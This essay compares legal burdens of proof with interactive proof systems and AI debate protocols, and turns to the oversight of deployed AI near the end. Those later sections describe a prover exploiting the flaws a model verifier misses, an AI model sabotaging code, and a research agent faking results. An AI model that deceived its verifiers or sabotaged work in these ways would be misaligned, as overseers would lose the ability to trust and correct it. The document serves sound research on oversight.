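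Blackstone's ratio compares how bad wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are. Michael DeKay pointed out in 1996 that this differs from predicting how many of each a court will make, though people often read the ratio that way. Suppose 1,000 people stand trial, 900 of them 95% likely to be guilty and the other 100 only 60% likely. A court with a 91% threshold convicts the first group, including about 45 innocent people, and acquits the second, including about 60 guilty ones. Its threshold follows the ten-to-one ratio, yet it frees only four guilty people for every three innocent people it convicts. The number of errors of each kind depends on how strong the cases are, which the threshold doesn't control.

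### Objections to reading the standard as a probability

Many claims have several parts. To win a negligence case, for example, a claimant may have to show that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. If a jury thinks each part is 70% likely and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the jury will find for the claimant if it considers the parts one at a time, but not if it considers the claim as a whole.

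The problem shrinks when the parts are connected, as they often are. If careless driving of this kind would cause such an injury 90% of the time, the whole claim is 63% likely. In 2013, Edward Cheng proposed a different answer, comparing the claimant's story with each rival story separately. In the independent case, the claimant's story has a probability of 49%, and the alternatives have 21%, 21% and 9%, so the claimant wins. But the court would then impose liability in cases where the claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. A court that wants to make as few errors as possible should apply the threshold to the whole claim, even though judges often instruct juries to assess it part by part.

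The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave another well-known objection in 1977. A rodeo's organisers count 1,000 people in the seats but have sold only 499 tickets. They sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. The probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, yet few people think the organisers should win on that basis, which would also let them win against all 1,000 spectators.

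People seem to distinguish between kinds of evidence that give the same probability. In experiments that Gary Wells published in 1992, mock jurors considered whether a company's bus had caused an accident. In one version, the company owned 80% of the buses on the road. In another, a witness who was right 80% of the time identified the bus. The jurors thought the company about equally likely to be responsible in both versions, but were far more willing to find it liable in the witness version. If they had only compared a probability with a threshold, they would have reached similar verdicts in both.

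One reply is that the organisers' failure to offer better evidence, such as a ticket inspector's testimony, is a reason to doubt them. This doesn't help if no better evidence could exist. A more general reply is that the costs in the formula should include the verdict's effect on future behaviour. If people who paid are as likely to lose in court as people who didn't, the threat of a lawsuit gives nobody a reason to buy a ticket. This reply keeps the decision-theoretic approach but gives up the simple rule that equal error costs always mean a 50% threshold.

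Among other critics, Prakken and Sartor write that reliable figures are usually unavailable, so legal reasoning about evidence has to be qualitative. Gordon and Walton reject thresholds such as 0.51 for civil cases and 0.81 for criminal ones. In their model, a claim meets the civil standard if the strongest argument for it outweighs the strongest argument against it. The intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", also requires the supporting argument to reach a minimum strength and to outweigh the opposing one by a minimum margin. Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires all of this, and the strongest opposing argument must also be weak.

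This avoids claiming to know the probability of guilt, but the audience must still give each argument a weight between 0 and 1, and somebody must choose the minimum strength and margin. Gordon and Walton leave those choices to the rules of each type of proceeding. They also refuse to add up weights, because arguments may not be independent. Five independent witnesses weighted 0.5 each would therefore lose to a single opposing witness weighted 0.6, unless somebody first combined the five into one argument with a higher weight. The threshold formula is hard to apply as a calculation, but it explains why a standard should rise when false acceptance becomes more harmful, which a ranking of arguments can't explain by itself.

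### What jurors do with the standard

The formula matters only if people decide differently when the standard changes. Dorothy Kagehiro and W. Clark Stanton tested this in 1985 by giving mock jurors a civil case with one of three standards. Some jurors received the usual legal definitions, and others received numbers: 51% for preponderance of the evidence, 71% for clear and convincing evidence and 91% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors given the numbers found for the plaintiff less often as the standard rose, but the legal definitions didn't have this effect.

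Different wordings of the same standard can affect verdicts, though. Norbert Kerr and colleagues found in 1976 that mock jurors were less likely to convict when given a strict definition of reasonable doubt than when given a lax one. Together, the two studies suggest that jurors can adjust how much proof they require, but often can't tell from traditional legal language how much to adjust it.

Neither experiment can show which instruction produces more accurate verdicts, because that would require cases in which the researchers knew the truth and the evidence was as messy as in a real trial. Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison or lose money because of their verdicts. Real jurors might be more cautious or pay closer attention to the instructions.

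Judges' own estimates are closer to Blackstone's threshold. In a survey that C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982, US federal judges put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90% on average, though they may not apply that figure when they decide cases.

Researchers can sometimes estimate one of the two error rates for real trials. Samuel Gross, Barbara O'Brien, Chen Hu and Edward Kennedy did so in 2014 for people sentenced to death in the United States. By the end of 2004, courts or officials had exonerated 117 (1.6%) of the 7,482 people sentenced since 1973. This count understates the number of wrongful convictions because many prisoners leave death row with a reduced sentence, after which lawyers and courts examine their cases much less closely.

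The researchers therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study. They treated removal from death row like dropping out and estimated that 4.1% of prisoners would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. They regarded this as a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, since some innocent people never prove their innocence.

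An error rate of about 4% doesn't show that jurors apply a 91% threshold, even though it is lower than the 9% chance of innocence that such a threshold would allow. The 9% applies only to the weakest case in which a jury should convict, while the 4% is an average over strong and weak cases. Jurors could produce the same average by applying a much lower threshold to mostly strong cases, or by applying a high threshold to probabilities of guilt they had overestimated. Death-penalty trials also differ from other trials in their crimes, their juries and the effort that goes into them, so the 4% figure doesn't carry over to burglary or fraud.

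The study also doesn't cover guilty people who were acquitted. Exonerations leave a record of wrongful convictions, but almost nobody keeps investigating a defendant's guilt after an acquittal. Without the number of wrongful acquittals, nobody can say whether courts come close to ten of them for each wrongful conviction.

### Who should have the burden

In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a case about a school district's plan for a boy with learning disabilities, the US Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the parents because the party asking a court to change something usually has to justify the change. By the same rule, a district that challenged a plan would have the burden.

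The parents' best argument was that a party shouldn't have to prove facts that only its opponent knows. The majority answered that the parents could get the facts by reading all the school's records about their child and obtaining an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's own. It concluded that these rights left the school with no unique informational advantage.

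Justice Ginsburg disagreed because the district knew what other schools in the area offered and had experience with similar children, while most parents lacked the knowledge to use the records effectively. She also thought that the burden would affect how carefully schools prepared their plans. She pointed out that the district offered Brian Schaffer suitable services only after a lower court had put the burden on it. But Brian was also starting high school, where the district had a special learning centre, so this one case can't show that the burden caused the change.

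An earlier case, *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), concerned a rule that deliberately favoured the weaker party. The US Department of Labor had applied a "true doubt" rule to disability claims by people such as Andrew Ondecko, who had mined coal for 31 years. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the claimant won. The US Supreme Court struck the rule down because a federal statute puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order. The Court was interpreting the statute and did not decide whether the rule was a good one.

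#### The better-informed party

Hyun Song Shin analysed the access argument in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994). In his model, two opposed parties may or may not have evidence, which they can hide but can't fabricate. A decision-maker draws conclusions from what they reveal. Shin concluded that the burden should fall on the party likely to be better informed.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the claimant and the defendant are equally likely to be in the right, and only the side in the right can have conclusive evidence. A claimant in the right has it with probability a, and a defendant in the right has it with probability b. If neither side produces anything, the probability that the claimant is right is

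(1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b)).

If a is 20% and b is 90%, this comes to 89%. A defendant in the right would almost certainly have had evidence to show, so its silence is strong evidence against it, whereas one can infer very little from the claimant's silence. If the court decides for the more probable side, the defendant loses when nobody produces evidence, so the defendant has the burden.

The conclusion depends on the judge knowing roughly how well informed each side is. If the judge wrongly believes that a company keeps detailed records, an innocent company with no records will lose. The calculation also treats a and b as fixed, although the choice of rule may affect them. A company has a reason to keep better records if it knows its silence will count against it, but may prefer to stay uninformed if it never has the burden.

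#### The cheaper evidence

Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier considered the expense of proof in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997). In their basic model, both sides know the truth and can prove it conclusively, but at different costs. The side with the burden produces its evidence only when the evidence is favourable, and otherwise gives up. The other side can therefore save its money, because it wins if its opponent produces nothing.

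Let q be the share of claims that are true, and let C and D be the claimant's and the defendant's costs of proving their case. Expected spending per dispute is qC if the claimant has the burden and (1 − q)D if the defendant does. Suppose 30% of claims are true, and proof costs a claimant $10,000 and a defendant $2,000. Expected spending is then $3,000 with the burden on the claimant and $1,400 with it on the defendant, so the defendant should have the burden. If proof costs each side $10,000, the figures are $3,000 and $7,000, and the claimant should have it.

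When costs are equal, the burden belongs on the side whose position is less likely to be true, because that side will need to produce evidence less often. This somewhat supports the usual rule if most claims are unfounded, but it supports the opposite rule for types of dispute in which most claimants are right.

In this calculation, every dispute ends correctly whichever party has the burden, and only the expense changes. In real disputes, evidence is rarely conclusive, and a party may be unable to afford evidence that would win the case. The share of true claims could also change with the rule. If each defendant had to spend $2,000 to prove their innocence, people would have more reason to bring unfounded claims in the hope of a settlement.

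#### Deterrence and lawful conduct

Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) is mainly about the standard of proof, despite its title. It examines how that standard affects what people do before any dispute arises. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, because people who commit them are more likely to be held liable. It also discourages, or "chills", some lawful and useful acts that could be mistaken for harmful ones. Kaplow argued that the standard should balance these effects and that the best balance has no necessary connection with a 50% probability that the act was harmful.

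For example, regulators might struggle to distinguish price cuts meant to destroy a rival from ordinary competition. Suppose a lower standard of proof would prevent 100 harmful price cuts a year that each cost society a net $10,000, but would also deter 300 useful ones worth $2,000 each. Society would gain $1,000,000 and lose $600,000, so the lower standard would be better. If the useful price cuts were worth $4,000 each, the loss would be $1,200,000 and the higher standard would be better. Neither calculation uses the probability that a particular defendant is liable.

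That probability can also be misleading because it depends on how well the law already deters harmful acts. Suppose a piece of evidence is four times as likely to appear after a harmful act as after a lawful one. If half of the acts that reach court are harmful, a defendant facing this evidence is 80% likely to have committed a harmful act. If the threat of liability works so well that only a tenth of them are harmful, the same evidence implies a probability of only 31%. A court that follows the 50% rule will then stop holding anyone liable on this evidence, and the deterrence that made harmful acts rare will disappear.

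Kaplow's approach suits a legislator better than a judge. It requires estimates of how many people will change their behaviour if the standard of proof changes, how harmful or useful their acts are, and how strong the evidence against each group tends to be. Hardly anyone has measured these quantities, so the argument is more persuasive as a criticism of the 50% rule than as a way to choose another threshold. The approach also allows a court to hold a probably innocent person liable if doing so deters enough harm. People who think a judgment should express a belief about what the defendant did will reject that.

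### Software makers and the evidence they hold

In *Schaffer*, the majority relied on access to the other side's evidence to help a party that lacks information, while Ginsburg would have moved the burden. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the rules on liability for defective products, combines the two remedies. It defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

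Suppose an insulin pump controlled by an AI system gives a patient a dangerous overdose. The patient has to prove that the pump was defective, that the harm occurred, and that the defect caused the harm. Hospital records may be enough to prove the harm, but the manufacturer has the software's logs and test results.

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. It can also take steps to protect trade secrets, and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
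2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It does the same if the patient shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
3. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.
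4. If the manufacturer discloses everything but the patient still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is so complex, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both. The patient must first show that whatever the court is to presume is likely.
5. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the right to request evidence as a way to help injured people prove their claims. The burden therefore starts with the patient and shifts only if the manufacturer withholds the evidence or the patient can't make use of it. Shifting the burden follows the same reasoning as Shin's model, since a manufacturer with helpful logs would have good reason to produce them. The shift also applies to a manufacturer that withholds damaging logs in the hope of winning.

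The fourth step may help less than it appears to. The Directive doesn't define "likely". If it means more likely than not, a patient in a court that already uses that standard has to prove almost as much to get the presumption as to win without it. A patient would gain more in a legal system that normally requires judges to be firmly convinced, even in civil cases.

Manufacturers also bear the burden of proof for certain defences. One is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't do so if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. Courts must also take into account any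 ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

The Directive, as corrected in May 2026, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must bring their national laws into line by 9 December. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older products, so many early disputes about AI software will fall under the old rules. Only individuals can claim under the new Directive, and they can't claim for damage to property used exclusively for work. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the European Commission must evaluate the Directive by 9 December 2030.

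## Where the comparison with legal burdens holds and where it fails

Cryptographers have themselves drawn the comparison with trials. In *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, Goldreich (2008) gives cross-examination as an everyday example of a proof that is a process instead of a fixed text. A witness who withstands an opponent's tricky questions has proved the facts for the court's purposes. Goldreich adds that an explicit limit on the chance of error is "an extremely strong form" of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

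*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) explains soundness to lawyers with a story. A man boasts to a mathematician that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. She picks a handful, hides it, and asks how many needles she is holding. If he can count them, he gives the right number by comparing the tree before and after; otherwise he has to guess.

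Cross-examiners also like questions whose answers they already know, but nobody can calculate how likely a practised liar is to get through cross-examination. The mathematician can work out how likely a bluffer is to guess right, and she can lower that chance by choosing from a wider range of numbers.

### Where the two systems agree

In both law and interactive proofs, a claim can fail without anybody refuting it. Prakken and Sartor write that when a party doesn't meet its burden of persuasion for a claim, the fact-finder "need not be convinced that it is false". Similarly, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a human verifier who has run out of rounds can reject a claim without being convinced that it is false.

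Leenes's *Burden of Proof in Dialogue Games and Dutch Civil Procedure* gives an example of what happens without such a default. In DiaLaw, a computer model of legal argument, two players argue until both accept the claim or the player who made it withdraws it. DiaLaw has no judge, so a dispute between two stubborn players never ends.

After a claim fails, a court usually refuses to hear it again, but an AI system can revise a rejected answer and submit it as a new claim, with a new chance of false acceptance each time. To get the same protection as courts, an overseer would need a similar rule against repeated attempts.

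Proof systems also put the burden on the party that knows more. Goldreich explains that they assume each party protects only its own interests, so the prover must make its case in a form a distrustful verifier can check. The European directive on defective products has a similar effect when it requires a manufacturer to disclose its evidence or face a presumption that its product was defective.

Criminal trials are a counterexample, because the prosecution has the burden of proof even though the accused usually knows better than anyone whether they committed the crime. A defender of the comparison could reply that the prosecution has more power to investigate, just as the prover has more computing power, but the more powerful party doesn't always have the burden either. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, the parents had it, although Justice Ginsburg thought the school district had the advantage.

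Finally, both systems set their rules in advance, though courts keep more discretion. Goldreich's verifier follows a predetermined procedure, and in prover-verifier games the verifier does best when it commits to its rule first. Prakken and Sartor note that judges can depart from the usual allocation of the burden when fairness requires it. Leenes adds that a judge may still require a defendant who merely disputes a claim to prove the opposite.

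A verifier can improvise too, within limits. The organiser in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* checks a conference schedule against 100 requirements. She could toss a coin before each check, picking a requirement at random on heads and following up whatever looks suspicious on tails. If she makes no mistakes, each check would then have at least a 0.5% chance of exposing a conflict, however misleading the AI system's answers are. Her suspicions may lead her to the conflict much sooner, but the guarantee comes only from the random checks. A cross-examiner relies entirely on suspicion and preparation, so has no such guaranteed minimum.

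### Which burden each debate protocol resembles

A debate has two opposed parties, so it resembles a trial more than a single-prover protocol does. Papers on debate protocols describe them in terms of complexity theory, and matching them to legal burdens requires interpretation.

In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, A writes out its whole computation and B must name a wrong step. B is in a similar position to a defendant in a contract case who says she was insane when she accepted the offer. Both lose if they stay silent or show too little.

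B has a harder task than someone who pleads self-defence to a murder charge, because raising a reasonable doubt is enough for an acquittal but never enough for B to win.

B also gets only one objection, which prevents a problem that Leenes describes in legal argument, where a party without the burden can stall by asking its opponent to justify one statement after another.

Prover-estimator debate puts the burden of persuasion on the prover, A, who earns little or nothing if neither side can find a mistake. The estimator, B, resembles an opponent who only has to cast doubt, an advantage that Leenes calls a "dialectical asymmetry". But B must state its doubts as probabilities, and it is penalised if A shows that those probabilities contradict one another. A defence lawyer, by contrast, can suggest three other suspects without saying how likely each one is.

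| Protocol | Result if nobody shows anything more | Closest legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Single prover | The claim fails | A claimant who has both burdens |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A's published computation stands | For B, a civil defendant who must prove an exception |
| Prover-estimator debate | A earns little or nothing | For A, a claimant who has the burden of persuasion |

The last match is the loosest, because a court gives a verdict in each case, whereas prover-estimator debate gives A a reward meant to shape its behaviour over many questions. A can have a true but fragile argument and receive almost no reward for it, without ever getting a ruling on whether it was right.

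### Repetition and a fixed body of evidence

A court that demands stronger proof will convict fewer innocent people but acquit more guilty ones. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, explains this trade-off with two curves. One shows how strong the evidence tends to be when the defendant committed a harmful act, and the other shows how strong it tends to be when the defendant did not. The curves overlap because some innocent people face stronger evidence than some guilty people do, so no threshold for conviction can avoid both kinds of error.

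For example, suppose we could score the strength of the evidence in every case. Innocent defendants have an average score of 0 and guilty ones an average of 2. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Score needed to convict | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |

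Justice Harlan described the same trade-off in *In re Winship*. He wrote that if criminal courts used the civil standard of proof, they would free fewer guilty people but run "a far greater risk" of convicting the innocent. Michael DeKay quotes the passage in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996).

A verifier can reduce both errors at once by repeating the protocol with fresh coins, because each repetition produces new evidence. If four independent runs each gave a score from these curves, their average would vary half as much as a single score. With the line still at 1, both errors would fall from 15.9% to 2.3%, and with nine runs to about 0.13%.

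Showing the same blurred recording to nine juries would not have this effect. Combining their verdicts would smooth out differences between jurors, but a recording that made an innocent person look guilty would mislead all nine juries. Questioning the same mistaken witness nine times has the same weakness.

Courts can still reduce both errors by finding more independent evidence, such as a second witness or a laboratory test, just as a verifier can through repetition. But a court depends on the evidence that events left behind, while a verifier can create new tests for as long as it has time to run them.

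### True claims without evidence

Completeness requires that an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim. Courts can't guarantee this. Someone who lent a friend cash without a witness or receipt may have a true claim and no way to prove it. Someone accused of a burglary who was asleep at home alone at the time may have no evidence of innocence, which is one reason not to put the burden of proof on the accused.

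Mathematics also contains truths that nobody can prove. Goldreich points to the theorems of Gödel and Turing, which show that some sets of true statements have no reasonable proof system. For instance, in any sound proof system, some computer programs that run forever cannot be proved to do so. A protocol designer avoids this problem by choosing in advance a set of claims for which a proof system exists, so completeness is partly a result of that choice. A court has less freedom to choose its claims, and it must decide the dispute over the loan even if no evidence of the loan exists.

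Other people have evidence but would lose too much by revealing it. Bamberger and colleagues cite work by Omri Ben-Shahar and Lisa Bernstein on companies that don't sue when a business partner breaks a contract, because proving their losses could reveal private business information worth more than the compensation. Defendants can face the same choice. According to a story that Bamberger and colleagues could not confirm, Coca-Cola settled a dispute with a bottler after a judge ordered it to reveal secret ingredients. If the story is true, the settlement is weak evidence about whether Coca-Cola had broken the contract.

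Zero-knowledge proofs convince a verifier that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. In the story of the pine tree, the mathematician learns only the number of needles in her own hand, which she can count herself. Similarly, an employer could use encrypted salary records to prove that it pays men and women equally without revealing anyone's salary.

This would make courts work more like proof systems when a litigant's evidence is secret and a computer program can check the claim. It would not help the person who lent the cash, or show that the salary records were accurate when the employer encrypted them.

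### Two different probabilities

Soundness limits the probability that the verifier accepts a claim, given that the claim is false, whereas a standard of proof concerns the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. Kaplow treats this reversal as central to understanding legal decision rules and explains that conventional burdens of proof depend on the second probability.

Suppose a verifier accepts every true claim and 5% of false ones. If provers submit 100 claims and 10 are true, the verifier accepts those 10 and, on average, 4.5 of the 90 false ones, so about 31% of the accepted claims are false. If 90 of the 100 are true, it accepts those 90 and, on average, 0.5 of the 10 false ones, so under 1% of the accepted claims are false.

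| Share of submitted claims that are true | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 0.55% |

The verifier is equally sound in every row. Kaplow's likelihood ratio connects the two probabilities. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the evidence is the verifier's acceptance, and the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. By Bayes' theorem,

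odds that the claim is true after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

If one claim in ten is true, the odds before acceptance are 1 to 9. Acceptance raises them to 20 to 9, which is a probability of 69%.

The soundness a verifier needs to meet a given standard of proof depends on what share of the claims are true. An overseer might want accepted claims to meet a 91% standard, the threshold derived from Blackstone's ratio. If one claim in ten is true, the verifier can accept only about 1.1% of false claims. If nine in ten are true, it can accept 90% of false claims.

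False rejections can also make a verifier's acceptances less reliable, even if the verifier is no easier to fool. If honest provers succeed with only half of the true claims, the first example produces 5 true acceptances and 4.5 false ones, so 47% of accepted claims are false instead of 31%.

Two pairs of models in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* show the effect of the base rate. In both pairs, the verifier accepted about 37% of the wrong answers, although one pair produced only eight wrong answers. When Flash-Lite checked Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 3 of the 112 accepted answers were wrong (2.7%). When Gemini checked GPT-5.5 on much harder questions, 110 of the 268 accepted answers were wrong (41%). The main reason for the difference is that 96% of the answers submitted to Flash-Lite were right, compared with 42% of those submitted to Gemini.

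The same paper's running score for a claim is easy to misread in this way. Each passed check multiplies the score, and if the target for false acceptance is 5%, the verifier accepts when the score reaches 20. A false claim has at most a 5% chance of ever scoring that high, but a score of 20 does not mean that the claim is 20 times as likely to be true as false.

Goldreich's comparison with reasonable doubt is most convincing when the error bound is tiny, as it is after twenty rounds of the graph protocol. But the comparison still requires an assumption about how often claims are true, and it fails if true claims are rarer than the verifier's mistakes.

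Soundness and legal standards of proof also apply at different times. A designer can prove soundness before any claim arrives, and the proof covers every false claim and every strategy for defending it. A juror applies a standard of proof after hearing one case, and has no theorem that covers every lie a witness might tell. But the juror can consider facts about the case that a general bound leaves out, such as a witness's reason to lie.

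Some legal scholars would change the question that courts ask. Cheng's *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013) compares the probabilities of rival stories instead of using a fixed threshold, but these are still probabilities given the evidence. Kaplow's approach is closer to a proof system. He argues that when a rule is meant to influence how people behave before any dispute, the base rate should not be central to choosing it. A court that followed this advice would weigh the same kinds of probability that soundness and completeness limit. This parallel is an inference from his argument, and it applies to the rules he recommends, not to those courts use.

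Even a correct probability may not settle what a court should do. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* discusses whether proof only requires showing that something is likely, a question raised by cases such as the rodeo that sold too few tickets for the number of people attending. A proof system doesn't have this problem because its designer has already defined what counts as sufficient proof.

### Aims that error bounds leave out

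The theorems about proof systems work in the same way whether the error limit is 5% or one in a million, so whoever builds the system has to choose the limit. In law, Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, would base that choice on how well a rule deters harmful acts and how many useful acts it discourages. The theorems don't cover deterrence, but an AI company could still consider it when setting the error limits for a safety check. A strict check might deter developers from submitting careless work, but it might also stop them from submitting useful work that is hard to document.

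Some legal rights are harder to express as a limit on errors. In *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, Bitan, Canetti and colleagues describe criminal defendants' right to inspect and challenge all the evidence against them, including the investigators' methods. Defendants have that right even if the investigators' software never makes a mistake.

Bamberger and colleagues give the example of FST, a New York program for analysing DNA evidence. Somebody appears to have changed the program after regulators approved it, and the change came to light once a defence expert could read the code. When police insist on keeping a tool secret, courts often deny the defence access to it. In other cases, prosecutors have dropped charges to avoid revealing how a tool works.

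With a zero-knowledge proof, the prosecution could show that it had run the approved version of a program without publishing the code. If the defence acted as the verifier and tossed its own coins, it wouldn't have to trust the prosecution. A talk abstract from Aarhus University makes the broader claim that cryptographic methods enable courts to honour every right, whereas current legal doctrines can't and so try to balance the harms.

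Cryptography can remove some conflicts between secrecy and proof, but somebody still has to decide which claims the prosecution must prove. A defendant may want to argue that the approved program was wrong from the start, and a proof that it ran as approved doesn't address that. The defence might also find a problem in the code that nobody had thought to turn into a claim.

Public trials raise a further difficulty because the original zero-knowledge proofs convince only the verifier who takes part. Anyone else might suspect that the two parties had agreed on the questions in advance. An appeal court or a newspaper reader would need a kind of proof that can convince someone who didn't choose the questions.

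### When the verifier is a model or a tired person

Bamberger and colleagues explain that in an ideal proof system, the chance of accepting a false claim depends only on the verifier's random choices. A language model or human reviewer also makes its own mistakes and can repeat them.

Suppose a model used as a verifier misses 5% of flaws. If its misses were independent from run to run, three runs would all miss the same flaw only once in 8,000 times. But if the model never notices one kind of flaw, and 5% of flaws are of that kind, three runs miss as many flaws as one. A prover that discovers which kind the model misses can use it every time, and the false acceptance rate could then approach 100%.

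Lecture slides by Goldreich, also called *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, point out that interaction adds nothing if the verifier is predictable, because the prover can work out every question in advance and send all the answers together. A language model that always gives the same reply to the same text is predictable in this way. Making its replies random helps only if the randomness affects what it checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites research showing that language models used as judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because the model wrote them. Random wording would not remove those preferences.

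The paper's theorems allow mistakes to be correlated, but they require the verifier to stay reliable when a prover tries to confuse it. A reviewer who carries out 98% of checks correctly on average might manage only 60% after an hour of long, confusing replies.

Fatigue also limits the value of repetition. The paper compares two ways for a person to check a multiplication of two matrices (grids of numbers). One is to redo the whole multiplication. The other is to run five short random tests, each of which catches a wrong answer at least half the time if done correctly. Both methods take the same total effort. The figures are based on assumptions about human reliability, not measurements.

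| Method | False acceptance, at most | Acceptance of true claims, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full check | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five short tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The short tests give a stronger guarantee that false claims will be rejected, but a weaker one that true claims will be accepted. A court faces the same trade-off when it raises its standard of proof. The figures also assume that short tests are easy to do well. The paper cites experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

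An overseer with such a verifier is therefore much closer to a court than the theorems imply. Repeating the same check may provide little new information, so the overseer needs a second reviewer or a different test that is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

Whoever does the checking, the probability that a false claim is accepted differs from the probability that an accepted claim is false. To get the second from the first, an overseer also needs to know what share of the submitted claims are true, and training can change that share. Suppose 90% of a model's claims are true, and the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the false ones. If further training leads the model to make riskier claims, only half of which are true, the share of accepted claims that are false rises from 0.55% to 4.8%, even though a test of the verifier would show the same error rates as before.

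## Burdens of proof in the oversight of deployed AI systems

An overseer needs more than a verifier's error rates to decide what to do about a rejected claim. In a company or a hospital, some system keeps running after a rejection, so "reject unless proved" is safe only if that system is tolerable.

### What stays in place after a rejection

Suppose an AI system writes 100 patches for a company's software, and 90 of them work. Accepting a faulty patch costs $100,000. A strict reviewer accepts half of the working patches and none of the faulty ones. A lenient reviewer accepts all the working patches and one of the ten faulty ones. After a rejection, the old software stays in use. If it works well enough, each rejection only causes a delay, which costs, say, $1,000. If attackers are exploiting a security hole in it, each rejection might cost $20,000.

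| Cost of each rejection | Strict reviewer (55 rejections) | Lenient reviewer (9 rejections, 1 faulty patch) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $55,000 | $109,000 |
| $20,000 | $1,100,000 | $280,000 |

The strict reviewer never accepts a faulty patch, but it is the better choice only in the first row. Soundness limits the harm from accepting false claims, but not the harm from the fallback, which is whatever stays in place after a rejection. Rejecting by default is therefore safe only if the fallback is acceptable.

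Rejecting a new AI model often just delays an upgrade, because the previous model is still available. Withdrawing a model that a hospital already depends on could harm patients. An overseer who may need to withdraw a system later should therefore keep the old way of working available.

### When the claim is a warning

Now suppose an employee reports that a deployed model has been sabotaging code. If the overseer applies the same rule that kept out an unproved patch, and rejects warnings unless somebody proves them, a possibly dangerous model keeps running by default. The overseer's procedure could be perfectly sound, meaning it never accepts a false warning, and still reject most of the true ones.

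Under the threshold formula from decision theory, a warning may need little proof to justify a pause. If ignoring a true warning would do 99 times as much harm as a needless pause, the overseer should pause the model whenever the warning is more than 1% likely to be true.

If every unproved warning stopped a model, anybody could stop any model by sending one. An overseer could instead treat a warning as criminal courts treat a plea of self-defence. The person who gives the warning would have to provide some evidence, and the developer would then have to show that the model is safe. In the meantime, the overseer could monitor the model more closely or pause it briefly.

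A disagreement about Anthropic's models shows why it matters which claim needs proof. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company thinks AI systems improving themselves may start to become a problem once AI progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. In August 2026 it reported that this hadn't happened yet, though it was less confident than before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then examined the company's reasoning with access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

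A plausible case that Anthropic's models were above the threshold would be enough to defeat the company's claim if it had to prove that they were below it, but not enough if METR had to prove that they were above it. Publishing more evidence might not settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders see even less of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers.

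### A safety case built on debate

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched how a developer might base a safety case on debate. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre.

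The argument has four links.

1. Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best strategies.
2. When they play that well, the system gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the system.
4. The system can't do unacceptable harm at that error rate.

#### What the protocol contributes

A sound debate protocol supports only the second link. The theorem for prover-estimator debate, which came out after the sketch, suits this purpose because it limits the average error over many questions, and the safety case needs only that average to be low.

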